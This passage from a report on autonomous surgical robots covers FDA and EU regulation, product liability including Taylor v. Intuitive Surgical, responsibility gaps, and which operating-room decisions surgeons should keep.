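| Carotid artery overlay | Low, since the surgeon makes every movement | Possibly death or stroke, if the surgeon relies on it |
| Bone milling from an approved plan | Moderate, since the surgeon approves the whole path | A badly placed implant |
| SRT-H clipping and cutting | High, since the software chooses the next task and the movements | A severed bile duct |

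A regulator who looked only at independence would ask for little evidence about the carotid overlay, even though a surgeon might follow a wrong outline into an artery. Independence and risk are also linked, because a person who checks an output can catch a mistake before it causes harm. Reviewers should credit a system for human supervision only if its maker has shown that the supervision works.

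In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-axis structure and wants the FDA to use it to set expectations for evidence. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers, warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful products and discourage investment. It also wants the framework to take account of clinicians' experience with these tools.

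### The December 2026 workshop

In *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the notice for the workshop of 2 and 3 December, FDA invited makers, clinicians, patients and the public to share their experience with such devices. According to the notice, federal agencies are replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) under an executive order. Both terms therefore appear in FDA documents from this period.

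According to Medmarc, the agenda covered terminology, technical considerations, likely benefits and risks, and policy for devices still in development. Terminology matters because the definition of "autonomous" determines which devices the word covers. A definition that includes any movement the surgeon did not directly command would cover a camera that follows an instrument, while one limited to robots that make their own plans would exclude a bone mill that cuts without a human hand on the tool.

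Agler's talk in August gives the clearest indication of how FDA staff see the benefits and risks. Her list of benefits included more consistent procedures, less fatigue and better access to care in remote places such as military bases. The first risk she listed was that a machine might carry out an error before the user could interrupt it. She also listed automation bias, its opposite (users rejecting good advice), loss of awareness, and failure to adapt to unusual anatomy.

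Her suggested safeguards include animal and clinical studies, validation of the algorithm and tests of how people use the device. These tests could measure how long surgeons take to regain control, but only if the FDA asks for that measurement.

Combining remote and autonomous robots in one workshop makes some sense, because delay affects both. A remote surgeon supervising an autonomous robot would see its mistakes late, and the command to stop would also arrive late. But remote surgery is much closer to routine use than autonomous surgery. *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* (Kelly, 2026) reported that companies were already preparing for remote surgery in the United States. If the FDA wrote one policy for both, questions about autonomy could delay remote surgery, or the more immediate demand for remote surgery could draw attention away from autonomy.

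Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA's guidance priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 include AI and surgical robots. That could mean finishing the draft on teleoperated robots before issuing anything on autonomous ones. The US government is also funding robots that the draft excludes. ARPA-H, a research agency in the same department as the FDA, announced up to $175.3 million over five years for work that includes autonomous robots to treat strokes, Medmarc reports.

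### The European Union

In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies, rather than a single regulator like the FDA, certify all but the lowest-risk devices. National authorities designate these bodies. Once a maker has the certificate, it can put the CE mark on the device.

The Medical Device Regulation divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of rising risk. Surgical console robots are typically in class IIb. Software that informs decisions about treatment is in class IIa by default, in IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and in III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An overlay that marks a carotid artery could therefore be in a higher class than the robot holding the instruments.

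One rule comes close to addressing autonomy directly. It puts a treatment device in class III if a built-in diagnostic function "significantly determines" how the device manages the patient. Its examples include closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators. A robot that identified the cystic duct and then clipped it would arguably fit this description. Its maker could reply that recognising a duct is not diagnosis, particularly if the surgeon has marked it first. The classification would matter a great deal to the maker because class III brings closer scrutiny of the clinical evidence.

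The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is, or is part of, a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. The Act adds a requirement that makers design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for problems, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

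The Act requires a stop to leave the system in a "safe state". A button that only halts the robot may not meet this requirement, since freezing in soft tissue is not always safe. The Act does not set a maximum takeover time or name any surgical decision that must stay with a person. A maker could satisfy its general wording by giving the surgeon authority to intervene but only half a second to do so, unless the notified body insists on evidence that surgeons can react that fast.

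Like US law, the Act allows for planned changes. If a maker describes in the original assessment how a learning system will change, those changes do not require a new assessment.

These requirements do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2027, but an amendment proposed by the Commission in November 2025 and agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of its requirements would apply only if the EU wrote them into device law. The Medical Device Regulation remains the main source of limits on robots sold in Europe today.

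## Who is responsible when a patient is harmed

A patient whose main bile duct is severed during gallbladder removal needs another operation to rebuild the duct and may have infections for years. To get compensation, the patient usually has to show that someone is legally responsible. Who that is depends partly on whether the surgeon made the cut unaided, made it while following a wrong AI overlay, or supervised a robot that made it.

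### Negligence, defects and warnings

A claim against a surgeon or hospital is usually for negligence. The patient has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent professional, and injured her as a result. American and British courts require her to show that each point is more likely than not to be true. An injury alone does not prove negligence, because even a careful surgeon can misread badly inflamed anatomy.

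A claim against the manufacturer is usually for a defective product. The defect can be a manufacturing fault in one robot, such as a cracked cable, a design fault in every copy, such as software that mistakes one duct for another, or inadequate instructions or warnings. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm a defect causes even if it took reasonable care. But many US courts judge designs by a standard closer to negligence, such as whether the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer design.

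Because patients rarely see a surgical robot's manual, most US courts apply the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn the patient by warning the doctor. The doctor then has to weigh the risks and explain them to the patient.

### Three ways to sever the same duct

If the surgeon moved the scissors by teleoperation, the case would resemble one over ordinary keyhole surgery. The patient's expert witness would check the video to see whether the surgeon had reached the critical view of safety before cutting. The hospital may be liable as the surgeon's employer, or for letting an undertrained surgeon use the robot. The manufacturer has a strong defence unless the instrument did something the surgeon did not command.

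A surgeon who follows a wrong overlay cannot simply blame the software. In *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, a white paper for the surgical society SAGES, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2025) write that surgeons can be negligent if they rely on advice that a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong. Courts have held doctors liable for following faulty guidelines and diagnostic software. Rejecting the software's advice may not protect a surgeon either, since a survey of the public cited in the white paper suggested that doctors who refuse an AI's advice to depart from standard care are no safer from blame if the patient does badly.

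Surgeons can check only part of what the software does. Cahill, Duffourc and Gerke point out in *The AI-enhanced surgeon* that the reasoning of these models is usually hidden. A surgeon can compare the outline with the visible tissue but cannot find out why the network drew it there. If fat hid the duct and the outline looked plausible, the surgeon might have been reasonable to follow it.

To win against the software's manufacturer, the patient has to show that the software was defective, which takes more than one wrong outline, and that it changed what the surgeon did. Suppose surgeons sever the duct in 3 of 1,000 operations without the overlay and 5 of 1,000 with it, and the overlay prevents no injuries. The overlay then causes two of the five injuries, or 40%. That is too low to show that it "more likely than not" caused any particular injury, so all five patients could lose if statistics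 were their only evidence. A recording of the surgeon changing course towards a wrongly marked patch would be much better evidence.

If the robot made the cut on its own, the patient has to show that the surgeon prepared or supervised the robot badly. A surgeon who had too little time to take over could not have prevented the injury, so failing to stop the robot would not be negligent. But the surgeon may have made a mistake earlier, for example by marking the wrong duct or using the robot on a patient with severe inflammation.

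The manufacturer might reply that the robot correctly cut the duct the surgeon had marked. The patient could answer that most bile duct injuries begin with a visual illusion, so the manufacturer should have expected the surgeon's mistake and built in an independent check, such as a dye.

| What happened | Main claim against the surgeon | Main claim against the hospital | Main claim against the manufacturer |
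|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon moved the scissors | Cut without an adequate view of the anatomy | Let an undertrained surgeon use the robot | The instrument moved without a command |
| The surgeon followed a wrong overlay | Trusted an outline that a competent surgeon would have doubted | Bought the software without checking it, or ignored known errors | The software or its warnings were defective, and this led to the cut |
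| The robot cut under supervision | Chose an unsuitable patient, marked the wrong duct or missed a chance to stop the robot | Did not train supervisors, or delayed a safety update | The robot chose the wrong duct, or its design left too little time to step in |

Several of these claims can succeed together. Hashimoto and colleagues use a bile duct injury to show how errors by a developer, a hospital and a surgeon can combine to harm a patient. They also note that manufacturers may use contracts to pass some of the financial risk to hospitals, so the defendant who made the mistake may not be the one who pays.

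In the United States, the patient's claim against the manufacturer also depends on how the FDA authorized the robot. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the design and labelling of devices with premarket approval, unless the manufacturer broke federal requirements. Devices with 510(k) clearance have much less protection. If the FDA required premarket approval for a robot that clips and cuts by itself, the manufacturer would face a stricter review but fewer lawsuits. An injured patient might then have a weaker claim against the maker of an autonomous robot than against the maker of a teleoperated one.

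Hashimoto and colleagues write that there is little formal precedent on surgical AI. The Texas lawsuits over the TruDi navigation system could set some, but they concern software that guided a surgeon rather than a robot that cut by itself.

### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

The Washington Supreme Court's *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017) is an important US ruling on who must receive warnings about a surgical robot. In September 2008, a surgeon used the da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate at Harrison Medical Center. The surgeon had done 80 to 100 of these operations by open surgery but only two with the robot, both supervised by an experienced colleague. Taylor was his first robotic patient without supervision.

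Intuitive had advised surgeons to start with simple cases. It also advised against operating on patients who had a body mass index of 30 or more or who had previously had lower abdominal surgery, and warned that the patient had to be tilted steeply head-down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had already had three lower abdominal operations. Because of his weight, the surgeon did not tilt him steeply.

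During the operation, Taylor's rectum tore. The surgeon switched to open surgery, and a colleague repaired the tear. Taylor then had respiratory failure, kidney failure and an infection. He was left incontinent and unable to walk without help, and died about four years later. A doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

The surgeon, his partner, their practice and the hospital settled before trial, leaving Intuitive as the only defendant. An expert for Intuitive testified that the surgeon had been negligent. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon, and an appeals court upheld the verdict. Taylor's widow argued that the jury should also have considered whether Intuitive had warned the hospital.

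The Washington Supreme Court agreed with her and ordered a new trial. State law requires manufacturers to provide warnings "with the product", so Intuitive had to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot. The learned intermediary doctrine did not remove that duty, because it lets a manufacturer warn the doctor in place of the patient, not in place of the hospital. The hospital needed the warnings to decide who could use the robot. Harrison required two supervised operations, while two other Washington hospitals required three and four. Experts at the trial had said that surgeons become confident with da Vinci only after 150 to 250 operations.

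The court also held that strict liability applies to inadequate warnings. The law's exception for products that are useful but unavoidably dangerous protects a manufacturer only if it gave proper warnings. But the court allowed Intuitive to argue at the new trial that the surgeon's negligence had broken the link between any missing warning and the injury. It did not find that Intuitive had caused Taylor's injuries.

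The Washington Legal Foundation (2017), a pro-business group, criticized the ruling, saying the majority had not explained how warning the hospital could realistically have helped Taylor. It quoted a dissenting judge, who wrote that Taylor could not recover damages for breach of a duty owed to someone else. The objection about causation has some merit, since the surgeon already had the warnings and operated anyway. But a hospital that knew of the warnings could have required more supervised operations or barred new users from taking difficult cases. A jury had to decide whether Harrison would have done so.

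Morrison Foerster, a law firm, called the case an outlier that courts elsewhere were unlikely to follow. The ruling is based on the wording of a Washington statute, so it does not bind other states. But its reasoning suits autonomous robots well. A hospital cannot sensibly decide who may supervise a robot unless the manufacturer tells it how quickly supervisors must react, how often the alarms are false and which patients to exclude.

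### The EU's new product liability law

Patients in the EU will soon have stronger claims against manufacturers. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The older law still covers robots sold before then.

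A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how a product's ability to learn affects its safety and, if its purpose is to prevent harm, whether it failed to do so. The second consideration could help a patient whose surgeon relied on software that was supposed to warn of a nearby duct but didn't.

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) has a preamble that guides courts but is not binding. It states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse, such as a machine operator losing concentration. A company that sells a robot needing an hour of unbroken attention could therefore struggle to blame a surgeon whose attention lapsed.

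The patient still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, including any legal requirement to keep logs, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
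- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works.

The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. The last one helps most in countries where courts normally demand a high degree of probability, and less where "more likely than not" is already enough.

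A surgeon's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. If a defective robot moved toward the wrong duct and the surgeon carelessly failed to stop it, the patient could claim the full amount from the manufacturer without having to work out how much each had contributed to the harm. The manufacturer could then try to recover part of that amount from the surgeon or hospital under national law.

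Manufacturers remain liable for defects in updates they control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. If an update substantially changes a product, the changed product can count as a new one. A robot sold in 2025 might therefore come under the new law if its manufacturer later added autonomous clipping. A hospital that substantially changed the software without the manufacturer's consent could be liable as a manufacturer.

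Under the directive, manufacturers escape liability if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under their control, although member states may restrict this defence. It could matter a great deal for learned policies, because a manufacturer might argue that nobody could have discovered how its network would respond to a very rare anatomy. But the preamble states that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. Courts will have to decide how to reconcile this statement with the defence.

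Patients will depend on the national laws that put the directive into effect, and not every country is ready. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

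The directive does not cover negligence by surgeons and hospitals. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with fault-based claims by letting courts presume a causal link in some cases and order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI, according to the European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and formally withdrew it in October 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states.

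A patient whose surgeon followed a wrong overlay therefore has new help in a claim against the software's manufacturer, but not in one against the surgeon. This may change. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough.

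### The responsibility gap

Courts can order a company to pay without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can make blame impossible to assign. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough. Neither the maker nor the operator can do that if the machine's behaviour comes from training that nobody fully understands. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

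A robot like SRT-H could fit his description. If it cut the main bile duct after misreading an unusual image, its engineers might find no faulty line of code, and the surgeon would not have chosen the movement.

One reply is that people can foresee a kind of error without predicting each instance. Drug companies do not know which patients will have a rare reaction, but they know some will, and they are responsible for deciding to sell the drug. Similarly, a manufacturer that knows its robot occasionally picks the wrong duct chooses how much to test it, what checks to add and whether to sell it. The philosopher Daniel Tigard (2021) goes further and argues that technology creates no responsibility gap, because people already have flexible ways of holding one another responsible.

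These replies work well when a manufacturer tested carelessly or hid known errors, but less well when it tested thoroughly, disclosed the remaining risk and still sold a robot that injured someone. In that case there may be nobody to blame, as when a careful surgeon injures a patient. The law can still make the manufacturer pay, and someone can still owe the patient an explanation and a serious effort to prevent the next injury.

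### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that people will blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. She used the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, for cases where the person nearest the machine takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which operators had to deal with confusing automated systems.

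The surgeon supervising a robot is an obvious person to hold responsible. Surgeons generally accept final responsibility as "captain of the ship", according to studies cited by Hashimoto and colleagues. If the robot cuts too quickly for anyone to stop it, that tradition may lead colleagues and patients to blame the surgeon, and surgeons to blame themselves, even though the surgeon had the least control over the cut.

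Surgeons still decide whether to use the robot, choose the patient and expose the anatomy, and they can refuse to supervise a system that gives them too little time to intervene. But they need accurate information about the robot to make that choice properly, and a junior surgeon may find it hard to refuse equipment that the hospital has just bought.

Taylor's case does not fit Elish's description well, even though Intuitive's defence focused on the surgeon. The surgeon controlled the instruments, knew that Taylor was not an ideal candidate and went against several pieces of advice. A better test of whether a surgeon is taking the blame for someone else is whether a competent surgeon, with the same information and the same few seconds to act, could have prevented the injury.

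The EU directive addresses only part of Elish's worry. It lets the patient recover full compensation from the manufacturer of a defective robot, but the surgeon may still face a claim from that manufacturer, a disciplinary hearing or a damaged reputation.

### Manufacturer liability, no-fault compensation and recorders

A simple remedy would be to make the manufacturer pay for any injury caused by a step its robot performed autonomously within its authorised use. The patient would not have to prove a defect, and the manufacturer could recover money from a surgeon or hospital that had been negligent. Britain's 2018 law on self-driving cars works similarly. The insurer pays the victim of a crash that an insured car caused while driving itself, and can then claim against whoever was at fault.

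A rule that made manufacturers pay for the injuries their robots cause would reward safer design. If a severed duct costs $500,000 on average and a robot severs 2 per 1,000 operations, its manufacturer would pay an average of $1,000 per operation. Halving the injury rate would save $500 each time. The rule would also reassure surgeons. *Surgeons’ perspectives on liability for the use of artificial intelligence* notes that the risk of liability might keep AI out of operating rooms.

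It can be hard to decide which injuries the autonomous step caused. If the surgeon exposed and marked the wrong duct and the robot cut it, both contributed. Manufacturers would also have a reason to ask for a surgeon's approval before every movement, so that they could call the step supervised and avoid the rule. Lawmakers could prevent this by defining a step as autonomous whenever the robot generated the movement, even if someone pressed a button to allow it.

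No-fault compensation avoids most of these arguments because a public or industry fund pays. New Zealand compensates patients for many treatment injuries without requiring proof of negligence, and in return largely bars them from suing for compensation. Sweden's patient insurance pays for many injuries that better treatment could have avoided, whether or not anyone was negligent. Under a scheme like New Zealand's, the woman with the severed duct might be compensated in all three cases without having to prove who made the mistake.

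A no-fault compensation fund does less than liability to encourage safety. If every manufacturer pays the same levy per operation, a manufacturer whose robot injures twice as many patients pays no more. The fund could charge manufacturers according to their injury rates, but it would then have to investigate what caused the injuries, which no-fault schemes are partly meant to avoid.

Both remedies work better with good records. The OR Black Box, an operation recorder that the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov developed in Toronto, already combines video, sound and the patient's vital signs. For an autonomous step, a recorder would also need to save the software version, what the software displayed or commanded, each approval by the surgeon and each attempt to stop the robot, all timed by the same clock. If separate clocks were one second apart, a prompt response to a two-second cut could look late.

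*Auditable medical AI in surgery* (2026) argues that after an adverse event, investigators will need to know when an AI system produced its output and on what basis. They can get the timing fairly easily from a recording. The recording can also show that the network labelled the wrong duct with 95% confidence, but it may not show why.

Staff may speak less freely around a recorder if they expect lawyers to replay the operation, and video can expose patients' private information. Because the hospital or manufacturer that holds the files may also be a defendant, an independent body could keep a sealed copy and release it to the patient, the defendants and safety investigators under the same rules.

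A sensible combination of rules would make manufacturers pay for injuries from autonomous steps, keep surgeons and hospitals liable for their own negligence, and require recordings to show which caused the harm. A no-fault fund could cover injuries whose cause remains unclear, so that patients could be compensated without the surgeon having to take the blame.

### What patients should know before they consent

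Consent to surgery requires an explanation of the procedure, its risks and benefits, and the reasonable alternatives. Hashimoto and colleagues would add what the AI does, how the surgeon can check and override it, what training and experience the surgeon has with it, and how care might differ without it. They also want surgeons to discuss the risks of malfunction, worse performance in some groups of patients, and loss of privacy.

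A patient offered "robotic surgery" should know whether the surgeon will control the instruments throughout or the robot will cut by itself. She should also know whether she is one of the surgeon's first patients with that robot, as Taylor was.

A surgeon using the hypothetical clipping robot could tell the patient that the robot will clip and cut the cystic duct while the surgeon watches. If the robot has treated 300 patients without a major bile duct injury, the surgeon should add that 300 is too few to show that the robot is as safe as a surgeon. The patient should be able to choose the same operation with the surgeon doing the clipping.

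The Hamlyn Symposium's *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics* asks whether consent can be informed if surgeons cannot explain what a system is doing, how uncertain it is and how it fails. Patients can give informed consent without understanding a neural network's calculations, just as they can without understanding the chemistry of an anaesthetic, but they need to know how often the system fails, in which patients, and what happens when it does. A more detailed consent form will not help if the surgeon cannot answer those questions.

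Hashimoto and colleagues also propose certifying surgeons to use particular AI tools. A surgeon who lacked the certificate and did not tell the patient could then be in breach of the duty to obtain informed consent, even if the operation met the usual standard. Patients could simply ask whether their surgeon was certified. But a certificate could become a convenient defence for hospitals and manufacturers. To be useful, it should require surgeons to catch realistic robot errors in time, not just complete a course.

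A patient's consent to the risks of surgery does not excuse a preventable injury. A patient who accepts that an operation can damage the bile duct has not agreed to careless supervision or a defective robot. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer also cannot use a contract to limit its liability to her.

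## Which decisions should stay with the surgeon

Most experts in robotic surgery do not expect machines to replace surgeons, according to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reports that a growing number of experts consider replacement the wrong goal. Experts agree much less about how many decisions a supervising surgeon has to keep.

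### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the requirement that a person can understand, direct and answer for what an automated system does. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2013, the campaign group Article 36 argued that a person who pressed a "fire" button whenever a light came on, knowing nothing else, would not be in meaningful control.

Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, applied the idea to surgery. In their view, a surgeon's approval counts only if the surgeon has enough time and information to make an informed judgement. What the surgeon has to do depends on the robot's level of autonomy on the 2017 scale, where da Vinci is level 0.

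| Level | What the surgeon has to do | What can make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| 0, teleoperation | Check that the instrument does what the surgeon intended | Very little, since the surgeon directs every movement |
| 1, guidance | Override the robot's corrections when they are wrong | Software that sets its own virtual boundaries needs more frequent checks |
| 2, a single task | Watch the robot and take over promptly | Soft tissue changes less predictably than bone |
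| 3, planning | Understand the proposed plans, compare them and choose in time | The software may not be able to explain a learned plan |

A hard virtual boundary protects an artery well because the surgeon cannot push through it, but it satisfies the duty at level 1 only if the surgeon can switch it off.

Ficuciello and colleagues also found a conflict in microsurgery, where surgeons join vessels so small that few people can do it well. A robot that stitched the vessels by itself could let less expert surgeons offer these operations, but perhaps only an expert can tell whether the robot is stitching properly. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether training could solve this, and leave the question open.

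### Augmented dexterity

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Gary Guthart of Intuitive proposed "augmented dexterity" in 2024. Hari, Chen and colleagues explain in *STITCH 2.0* (2025) that the robot performs a small, well-defined part of the operation while a surgeon supervises closely, ready to take over at any moment. The robot would first draw its planned movement over the live picture for the surgeon's final approval, according to CITRIS's *Goldberg proposes robot-assisted surgery in new paper*. Goldberg and Guthart hope to raise good surgeons to the level of the best, according to their abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Article intro* (2024).

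The name "augmented dexterity" suggests a machine that only refines the surgeon's movements. The roboticist Russell Taylor describes that kind of help as "like power steering in a car" in Becker's ASC's *Surgery's future gold standard*. Augmented dexterity goes further, because the robot generates the movement. *AGRO-SUVIDE* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which Goldberg and Guthart co-wrote, calls it "a palatable alternative to 'supervised autonomy'". In practice, it is a cautious form of supervised autonomy, with short steps and a preview of each one. A patient who heard only the name might not realise that the robot would stitch by itself.

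In two experiments, robots did much better when a person could step in once or twice. Jin and colleagues programmed a da Vinci research robot to remove foam fragments from a sticky gel, a stand-in for dead tissue in a wound. The robot removed a given fragment 85% of the time. It removed three in a row in 60% of trials, and in 95% when a person could step in once. If errors were independent, the figures would be almost the same, with a 61% chance of three successes (0.85³) and a 94% chance of at most one failure (0.85³ + 3 × 0.15 × 0.85²). On an artificial wound, a robot built by Hari and colleagues completed 74% of the planned stitches well enough to close the gap, and all of them when a person could step in twice.

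These results support close supervision for tasks where failures are obvious and easy to repair, such as a fragment left in the gel or a tangled thread. They provide little evidence about errors that are harder to notice or repair, such as a robot smoothly clipping the wrong duct.

### The case for greater autonomy

*Will your next surgeon be a robot?* (Schmidgall, Opfermann and colleagues, 2025) reviews autonomy in robotic surgery. One co-author, Axel Krieger, created the bowel-stitching robot STAR and has argued that more autonomy would make surgery more consistent and improve access to care.

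*ARTS* (2026), a paper from Krieger's group, sets out the argument that robots could make surgery more consistent. Patients' results still depend heavily on the individual surgeon's skill, and teleoperation reduces but does not eliminate the fatigue that leads to errors. A robot does not get tired, and every hospital could have the same software. The evidence for greater consistency is mixed so far, as the measurements of STAR's stitches showed.

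The argument from access starts with a shortage. Krieger said in the talk covered by Becker's ASC that the number of operations was projected to more than double in ten years. The Lancet Commission on Global Surgery estimated in 2015 that low- and middle-income countries needed 143 million more operations a year.

However, if every robot needs its own surgeon watching throughout, a hospital with five surgeons can still run only five operations at once. To treat more patients, the robots would have to work faster than surgeons, need supervisors with less expertise, or share a supervisor. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, was slower than a surgeon, and supervisors with less expertise may miss its mistakes. If one surgeon oversees three operations and each needs attention 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once 2.8% of the time, or almost two minutes in every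 hour. At those moments at least one patient has to wait, which could be dangerous if an artery is bleeding.

The argument that autonomous robots would widen access to surgery could also fail because of cost. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that fully autonomous robots, if they are ever built, might be so expensive that they would be used only for rich patients and in places without ordinary surgery, such as spacecraft and battlefields.

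### Which tasks may come first

Assistance will come before autonomy, according to a May 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Urology* that Nordqvist (2026) reports on in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. The near-term uses it lists are recognising anatomy, navigating, detecting errors early, giving feedback on skills and guiding the surgeon during a procedure. In all of these, the surgeon still makes the movements. The review describes autonomous soft-tissue surgery as at an early stage.

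*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* suggests some tasks that a robot might perform by itself in chest surgery: positioning the camera, holding tissue aside, sealing standard vessels and stapling along a boundary in the lung that AI has identified. It predicts delays because of breathing, shifting organs and the nearby great vessels. Mistakes in these tasks would have very different consequences. A surgeon can correct a bad camera angle in a second, but a staple line in the wrong part of the lung may mean the patient loses healthy tissue. Technical readiness for automation is therefore a poor guide to which decisions a surgeon should give up.

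### Four reasons to reserve a decision

The irreversibility of a surgical act is a good reason for a person to check and approve it beforehand, but a weak one for insisting that a person perform it by hand. Surgeons already let machines do irreversible things. *Surgery 4.0* gives the examples of lasers that reshape the cornea, robots that mill bone and machines that deliver a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain. In each case, a clinician settles the plan first.

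**The situation is rare.** A robot may have little or no training on an unusual case, and its maker may not know how often it fails on one. Goldberg said in a 2015 interview, quoted by Nautilus, that he wanted robots to do "very mundane things reliably" and did not see how a robot could innovate as surgeons do. Learned policies have since become flexible enough to pick up a dropped needle, but that is far simpler than devising a new operation.

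Still, software may have more examples of a rare case to learn from than a surgeon does. A surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year would see a one-in-a-thousand anatomy about once a decade, whereas a collection of 20,000 recordings might contain 20 examples. This helps only if someone has trained and tested the robot on such cases. The SRT-H researchers did neither, because they excluded organs with unusual anatomy.

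**The choice depends on the patient's values.** Suppose removing more tissue around a tumour would cut the risk of recurrence from 10% to 6% but raise the risk of permanent incontinence from 5% to 15%. The wider operation would prevent 4 recurrences per 100 patients and cause 10 cases of incontinence, so it is worthwhile only for a patient who considers a recurrence more than 2.5 times as bad as incontinence. Software may estimate the risks better than a surgeon can, but surgical data can't show how a particular patient weighs them. The surgeon's only special authority on that question comes from having asked the patient beforehand.

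**Someone must be answerable.** Ficuciello and colleagues argue that robots are not moral agents and cannot be blamed or punished, so people have to oversee them. But this applies equally to a stitch and an amputation, so it can't be used to choose which decisions to reserve for the surgeon. A manufacturer can also answer for a machine's decision, even when no surgeon made it. The argument works best as a requirement that, however authority is divided, the person who has to answer for a decision has a real chance to change it.

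### Five decisions in the operating room

The table below shows what these reasons imply for particular decisions. The last column is a judgement based on current evidence and could change with better evidence.

| Decision | Can it be undone? | Is it rare or untested? | Does it depend on values? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a stitch | Usually | Not in ordinary tissue | No | The robot, under supervision |
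| Cutting the cystic duct | No | Only in unusual anatomy | Hardly | The surgeon identifies the duct and approves the cut; a robot might make it |
| Extending a cancer resection | No | Often | Yes | The surgeon, guided by what the patient said beforehand |
| Converting to open surgery | No, the patient keeps the wound | Uncommon | Partly | The surgeon; the robot may suggest it but never delay it |
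| Stopping the operation | A pause, usually; abandoning it, not always | Often | Sometimes | Either may pause; only the surgeon may abandon it |

Stitching is the easiest task to delegate to the machine because a surgeon can remove a bad stitch and try again. However, each attempt makes another hole, which is a risk in a fragile blood vessel.

Cutting the duct is irreversible, which is a reason to leave it to the surgeon, but in ordinary anatomy it is also routine, which is a reason to give it to a well-tested robot. Having the surgeon choose the duct and the robot cut it resolves some of this conflict, because the dangerous mistake is usually choosing the wrong duct, not cutting badly. But surgeons make that mistake too, so an independent check, such as a dye, would probably protect the patient more than a rule about who decides.

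The decision to extend a resection has the strongest case for staying with the surgeon. Extending it is irreversible, each tumour is different, and the patient is asleep when the question arises. Little existing technology could take over the decision either. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) found only three earlier studies in which a robot had removed a three-dimensional tumour-like mass by itself. A robot could still cut along a line set by the surgeon, if the surgeon chose that line after discussing the trade-off with the patient before the operation.

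Both converting to open surgery and delaying the conversion can cause irreversible harm. An unnecessary conversion leaves the patient with a large wound, but a late one can let the patient bleed to death. Requiring the surgeon and machine to agree before converting would be dangerous because a disagreement could cause delay. Surgeons may also persist too long with a keyhole operation because they have already put so much work into it, and software that detected a lack of progress could help by prompting them to reconsider.

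A robot should be free to pause whenever its sensors detect a problem, provided it does so in a way that suits the task. The surgeon should decide whether to abandon the operation, since that could mean closing a patient with a tumour still inside. Patients differ in whether they would accept a high risk of dying during surgery to have it removed.

### Whether a human veto could cost lives

The spine surgeon Bryce Basques expects that a robot will eventually operate at least as well as the average surgeon, according to *How soon until AI physically replaces surgeons?* in Becker's Spine. If he is right, letting surgeons overrule the robot could harm patients.

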